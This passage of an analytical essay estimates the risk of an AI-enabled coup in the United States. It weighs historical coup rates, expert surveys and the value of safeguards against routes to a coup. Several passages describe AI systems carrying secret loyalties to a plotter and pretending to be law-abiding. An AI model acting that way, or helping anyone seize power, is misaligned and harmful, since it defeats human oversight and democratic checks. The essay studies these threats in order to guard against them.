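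But a constant rate is a poor assumption when the technology is changing. It implies that a coup is as likely next year as in the thirtieth year, even though next year's AI may be unable to replace the people a coup would need. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. The danger could be greatest soon after that, before governments have rules and tested safeguards for such systems.

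If the whole 10% falls within one five-year window, the risk is about 2.1% a year during the window and zero outside it. A forecaster using the thirty-year average of 0.35% a year would underestimate the risk during the window by a factor of six. They would also put the risk over the next decade at 3.5%, when it would be 10% if the window fell inside the decade and zero if it came later.

No AI-enabled coup has happened so far, but that does not help much in choosing between these patterns. Nobody has had AI capable enough to carry one out, so there would have been none whether the later risk was high or low.

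### What historical coup rates can and cannot tell us

Another approach is to ask how often coups happen, without considering the steps that lead to them. Powell and Thyne count 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. That is about 7.5 attempts and 3.7 successes a year. With about 150 states on average over the period, the yearly risk of a successful coup was about 2.5% per state. At that rate, a state has about a 53% chance of at least one successful coup over thirty years.

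The 53% figure is a poor estimate for the United States because coups are unevenly spread across countries. Only 94 states had coup attempts. Europe had twelve attempts, four of which succeeded. If Europe had about 35 states on average, the yearly risk of a successful coup in a European state was roughly 0.2%, or about 5.5% over thirty years. Using a European comparison instead of a worldwide one therefore cuts the yearly rate by a factor of more than ten.

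The United States had no successful coup in those 61 years, but one country's record is too short to establish the annual risk. If the true risk had been 2% a year, the country would still have had a 29% chance of going the whole period without a coup. At 0.35% a year, the chance would have been 81%. A forecaster therefore needs to combine the American record with those of similar countries, and has to decide which countries are similar.

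#### Established democracies

Svolik's figure for older democracies, a 1 in 200 yearly risk of breakdown through a military coup, is a natural choice. It comes from the research in *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014). *Which Democracies Will Last?* uses a model to test the data for a point in a democracy's life at which the risk of breakdown falls sharply and stays low, rather than setting in advance when a democracy counts as established.

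A risk of 1 in 200 a year comes to 14% over thirty years. This is more than Davidson's 10%, even though Svolik's figure includes no danger from AI. The main reason is probably that other things besides age protect a democracy. Svolik found more breakdowns in poor and stagnating economies, and the US economy is neither.

Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, accounts for both income and democratic history. He estimates that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely low, and far lower than for any democracy that has failed. If he is right, nearly all of Davidson's 10% has to come from what AI changes.

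Treisman warns that such a forecast holds only if current trends and mechanisms persist, and there are two reasons to doubt that they will. First, AI could replace the soldiers who now make military coups so rare in mature democracies. Second, the V-Dem Institute (2026), which rates democracies worldwide, reported that democracy in the United States was deteriorating at unprecedented speed and that backsliding had reached well-established democracies.

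Treisman's work also bears on how to divide the risk between routes. He classified how democracies had ended, using three measures of democracy. Leaders already in office were responsible for 39% of breakdowns by one measure, 49% by another and 76% by the third, which begins only in 1972. Coups accounted for most of the rest. By all three measures, coups have become rarer than takeovers by incumbents, mainly because the number of coups fell sharply. Weighting the routes by the older pattern would therefore give too much weight to coups by generals and too little to takeovers by presidents. None of the measures includes a rate for takeovers by company executives.

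#### The success rate

Half of the coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's data succeeded, close to the 40% Davidson gave for technical success, but the two figures have different starting points. Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts, so a plot that collapses in secret or ends in an early arrest does not lower their success rate. Davidson's 40% applies from the moment an executive decides to go ahead, and a secret loyalty could fail at many points before anyone outside the company noticed.

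The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* shows how much the starting point matters. Between 1945 and early 2026, it records 472 coups that succeeded, 408 attempts that failed and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. The success rate is 54% if only actual attempts are counted and 41% if the conspiracies are included.

That 41% does not confirm Davidson's figure. Historians never hear of some conspiracies, and counting those would lower the rate further. Powell and Thyne leave plots out partly because governments sometimes invent or exaggerate them to justify repression, and removing the invented ones would raise the rate. The people involved were also planning ordinary coups, with human accomplices who could lose their nerve or inform on them.

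The counts are not final either. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne announced on their data page that larger updates in the following weeks would lead to substantial revisions.

### Forecasts of democratic backsliding

Expert forecasts can take account of recent events and of AI, which historical rates cannot. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists. They divided 100% between four descriptions of the American political system in 2032:

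| The United States in 2032 | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on those in power | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 41% |
| Unfair elections, weak checks | 27% |
| Leaders who cannot be voted out and face no real checks | 8% |

The last description is close to the end point of an executive coup. But the 8% includes cases in which AI plays no part, so it cannot simply replace Davidson's estimate. It also refers to the situation in a single year, so a leader who seized power in 2029 and lost it in 2031 would not count, and neither would a coup in 2035.

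The 8% may be somewhat high. Bright Line Watch adjusts some of the experts' other forecasts because the experts have been too pessimistic in the past. Their rating of American democracy had also risen from 57 to 60 out of 100 since the survey in February and March. Still, 8% within about six years is far above anything Treisman's approach would suggest. The two methods differ in whether they treat the United States as still similar to the rich, old democracies in the historical data.

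#### The LEAP survey

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth round, from May and June 2026. One question concerned the world's ten largest economies, of which China and Russia already count as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

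Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten to stay at about two until 2040. If AI progress was rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of the number reaching four or more and a 5% chance of it reaching five or more. "Rapid" meant that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, which is similar to the first premise of the coup chain.

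If the eight democracies were independent and equally likely to become authoritarian, a 25% chance that at least two would do so implies a chance of about 12% for each country. The chance that at least three would do so is then about 6%, close to the experts' 5%. If a single cause, such as cheap AI surveillance, were likely to make many of these democracies authoritarian together, the chance of at least three would be much closer to the chance of at least two. The experts' answers therefore do not suggest that they expect the eight to become authoritarian together, although a few countries with much higher risks than the others could produce the same pattern.

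The 12% is an average, and the experts may have been thinking more of some countries than of others. It also covers every way a democracy could become authoritarian. Someone who accepted the 12% and thought the United States was about average could consistently put the risk of an AI-enabled coup there by 2040 at 10% if AI progress was rapid. An estimate of 18% would be consistent only if they expected many of the coups to be too brief to change the country's classification.

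That classification comes from the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which places "hybrid" regimes between democracies and authoritarian states, so a democracy must decline a long way before it counts as authoritarian. According to Democracy Without Borders, seven countries changed category in 2025, and only Angola became authoritarian. The index rates whole political systems regardless of how they changed, so a gradual concentration of power could count even if nobody carried out a coup. A coup in China or Russia would not change the number of authoritarian states.

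#### Comparing the figures

| Estimate | Event | Place and period | Must AI enable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXRP interview: 10% | AI-enabled coup | United States, no date | Yes |
| Powell and Thyne: 3.7 a year | State insiders unseat the executive for at least a week | World, 1950–2010 | No |
| Svolik: 0.5% a year | Military coup ends a democracy | Democracies more than about 20 years old | No |
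| Bright Line Watch: 8% | Leaders cannot be voted out and face no real checks | United States in 2032 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 25% | At least two large democracies become authoritarian | Eight countries by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | No |

These figures help identify the claims a forecaster would have to defend, though none of them can confirm or refute Davidson's figure. A forecaster who estimates a 10% risk for the United States over thirty years has to argue that AI adds a great deal to Treisman's historical risk, but not that American democracy is more fragile than the political scientists in Bright Line Watch's survey already think it is.

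A direct expert estimate of AI-enabled coup risk would be a better comparison. In February 2026, organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed leaders in that field and in AI safety. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but the survey did not ask for a separate probability of takeover by humans using AI. When asked about priorities, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing such a takeover. That does not show how likely they thought it was, since people may want more spent on a problem because it is neglected.

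### What a safeguard is worth

The choice of structure also affects which safeguards look most valuable. If a company coup were the only possible kind, Davidson's 10% would come from a single chain. A safeguard that halved either the chance of the likely developments or the chance that an executive decided to go ahead would then cut the estimate to 5%.

With two routes, those safeguards no longer reduce the risk equally. The total risk is 18.4% when the company and executive routes share the likely developments. Halving the chance of those developments still halves the risk, to 9.2%, but halving the chance that a company executive goes ahead reduces it only to 14.2%, because a president could still attempt a coup.

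The earlier example of three routes that all depend on military AI shows the same effect. Deployment has a 40% chance, and each route then has a 25% chance of success, for a total risk of 23.1%. Halving the chance of deployment cuts the risk to 11.6%. Closing one route completely cuts it to 17.5%, about half as large a reduction.

The benefit of closing one route depends on how strongly the routes are linked. In every row of this table, each of the three routes has a 10% chance of success.

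| How the three routes go together | Risk with all three open | Risk with one closed |
|---|---|---|
| They are mutually exclusive | 30% | 20% |
| They are independent | 27.1% | 19% |
| They share a condition with a 40% chance | 23.1% | 17.5% |
| They share a condition with a 20% chance | 17.5% | 15% |
| They always succeed or fail together | 10% | 10% |

Closing one route reduces the risk less when the routes are more strongly linked, because a coup by that route could have happened by another anyway. A forecaster who wrongly treats linked routes as independent will therefore overestimate both the benefit of closing one and the total risk.

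This also means that routes with equal probabilities may not be equally worth closing. Adding a secret build-up of force to the example, with an independent 10% chance, brings the total to 30.8%. Closing that route reduces the risk by nearly eight percentage points, while closing one of the three that depend on military deployment reduces it by only about five, even though its probability is also 10%. The secret build-up matters more because it can succeed even if the armed forces have not deployed the AI, which the other three routes require.

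The benefit of each safeguard also depends on how many others are already in place. Counting only the three deployment-dependent routes, closing them one at a time lowers the risk from 23.1% to 17.5%, then to 10%, then to zero. The first closure removes less than six percentage points and the last removes ten, so a government that judged the whole programme by its first result might give up too early.

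#### If the plotter can switch

These figures assume that a separate plotter uses each route and gives up if that route is closed. If the plotter instead switches to another route with the same chance of success, closing the first leaves the risk at 23.1%. If the plotter is equally likely to give up or switch, the risk falls to 20.3%.

If a single plotter picks the most promising route, closing that route reduces the risk only by the difference between it and the next best. If the three routes have success rates of 30%, 25% and 20% after deployment, closing the best one reduces the overall risk from 12% to 10%. Closing either of the others instead makes no difference. Halving the chance of deployment would still halve the risk, because the plotter needs deployment whichever route they choose.

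Opportunists would switch routes less than this, and Davidson and colleagues think removing easy opportunities might prevent most attempts. Closing a route is much less effective against a determined head of state.

#### Cross-cutting and route-specific rules

Davidson and colleagues propose eight rules for the use of AI and state which path to a coup each would block. Six address one kind of coup each. They include the four measures against the military routes described earlier, a rule that AI systems should refuse to help insert secret loyalties, and a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests.

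They describe the other two as cross-cutting. One is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. The other is that people outside a small group should have access to AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work, so that no plotter has a large advantage in planning.

A cross-cutting rule does not have to be very effective to be worthwhile. In the 23.1% example, a rule that cut every route's success rate by 30%, from 25% to 17.5%, would reduce the total to about 17.5%. Closing one route completely would achieve the same reduction, but a plotter could not avoid the cross-cutting rule by switching routes.

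A rule with this label can still affect some routes more than others. Training systems to follow the law directly hinders a president who wants them to obey an illegal order, but it does much less against a secretly loyal system that only pretends to be law-abiding. Davidson and colleagues also point out that inserting a secret loyalty, like some other steps towards a coup, may not be illegal, so they propose a separate rule for it.

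Conversely, some measures against one route would help with others. Davidson and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch that is under human control and does not depend on the AI's judgement. They list it as a defence against secret loyalties, but it could also stop systems that a hacker had taken over. It could stop systems that openly obeyed a president too, provided the president did not control the switch.

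#### Reducing the shared condition

None of the eight rules limits how much of the armed forces AI may replace, although such a limit seems especially valuable given the arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to push governments towards deployment, so deployment may be hard to prevent. In an appendix, they float a narrower restriction under which fully autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens and only human soldiers would deal with a domestic uprising. If the restriction held, an army could use such weapons abroad without giving a plotter the same force at home.

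Halving a shared condition in this calculation means halving the chance that the armed forces deploy enough AI for a coup. Buying half as many robots might barely change that chance. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that a coup could succeed with 10% of military systems secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing in response to a constitutional crisis.

The number of leading AI projects is another shared condition. Davidson thinks two separate companies would provide much of the protection, because each could check the other's systems for secret loyalties. One company's system could also operate a military robot while the other's had the ability to shut it down. He would prefer several regulated projects to a single central one. But he thinks a very carefully designed central project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when companies faced few constraints and there was little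 to stop a president from demanding AI without guardrails.

#### If the plotter can remove the safeguard

If one safeguard protects against every route, its failure can leave every route exposed. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they recommend. They expect some to be more durable, such as contract terms that a government cannot change on its own and rules with so little downside that a leader would struggle to justify dropping them.

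In the same example, a rule that halved the success rate of each of the three routes would reduce the risk from 23.1% to 13.2%. If there were a 30% chance that someone removed the rule before it was needed, the risk would be 16.2%, still lower than the 17.5% from closing one route permanently. If the chance of removal were above about 43%, closing the one route would reduce the risk more.

That comparison treats removal of the rule as equally likely whether or not anyone is planning a coup. But a leader who intends to seize power has the most reason to remove the rule, and one who can remove it probably faces weak checks elsewhere too. The estimate should therefore use the chance that the rule survives when a capable plotter wants it gone, which may be much lower than its chance of surviving in general.
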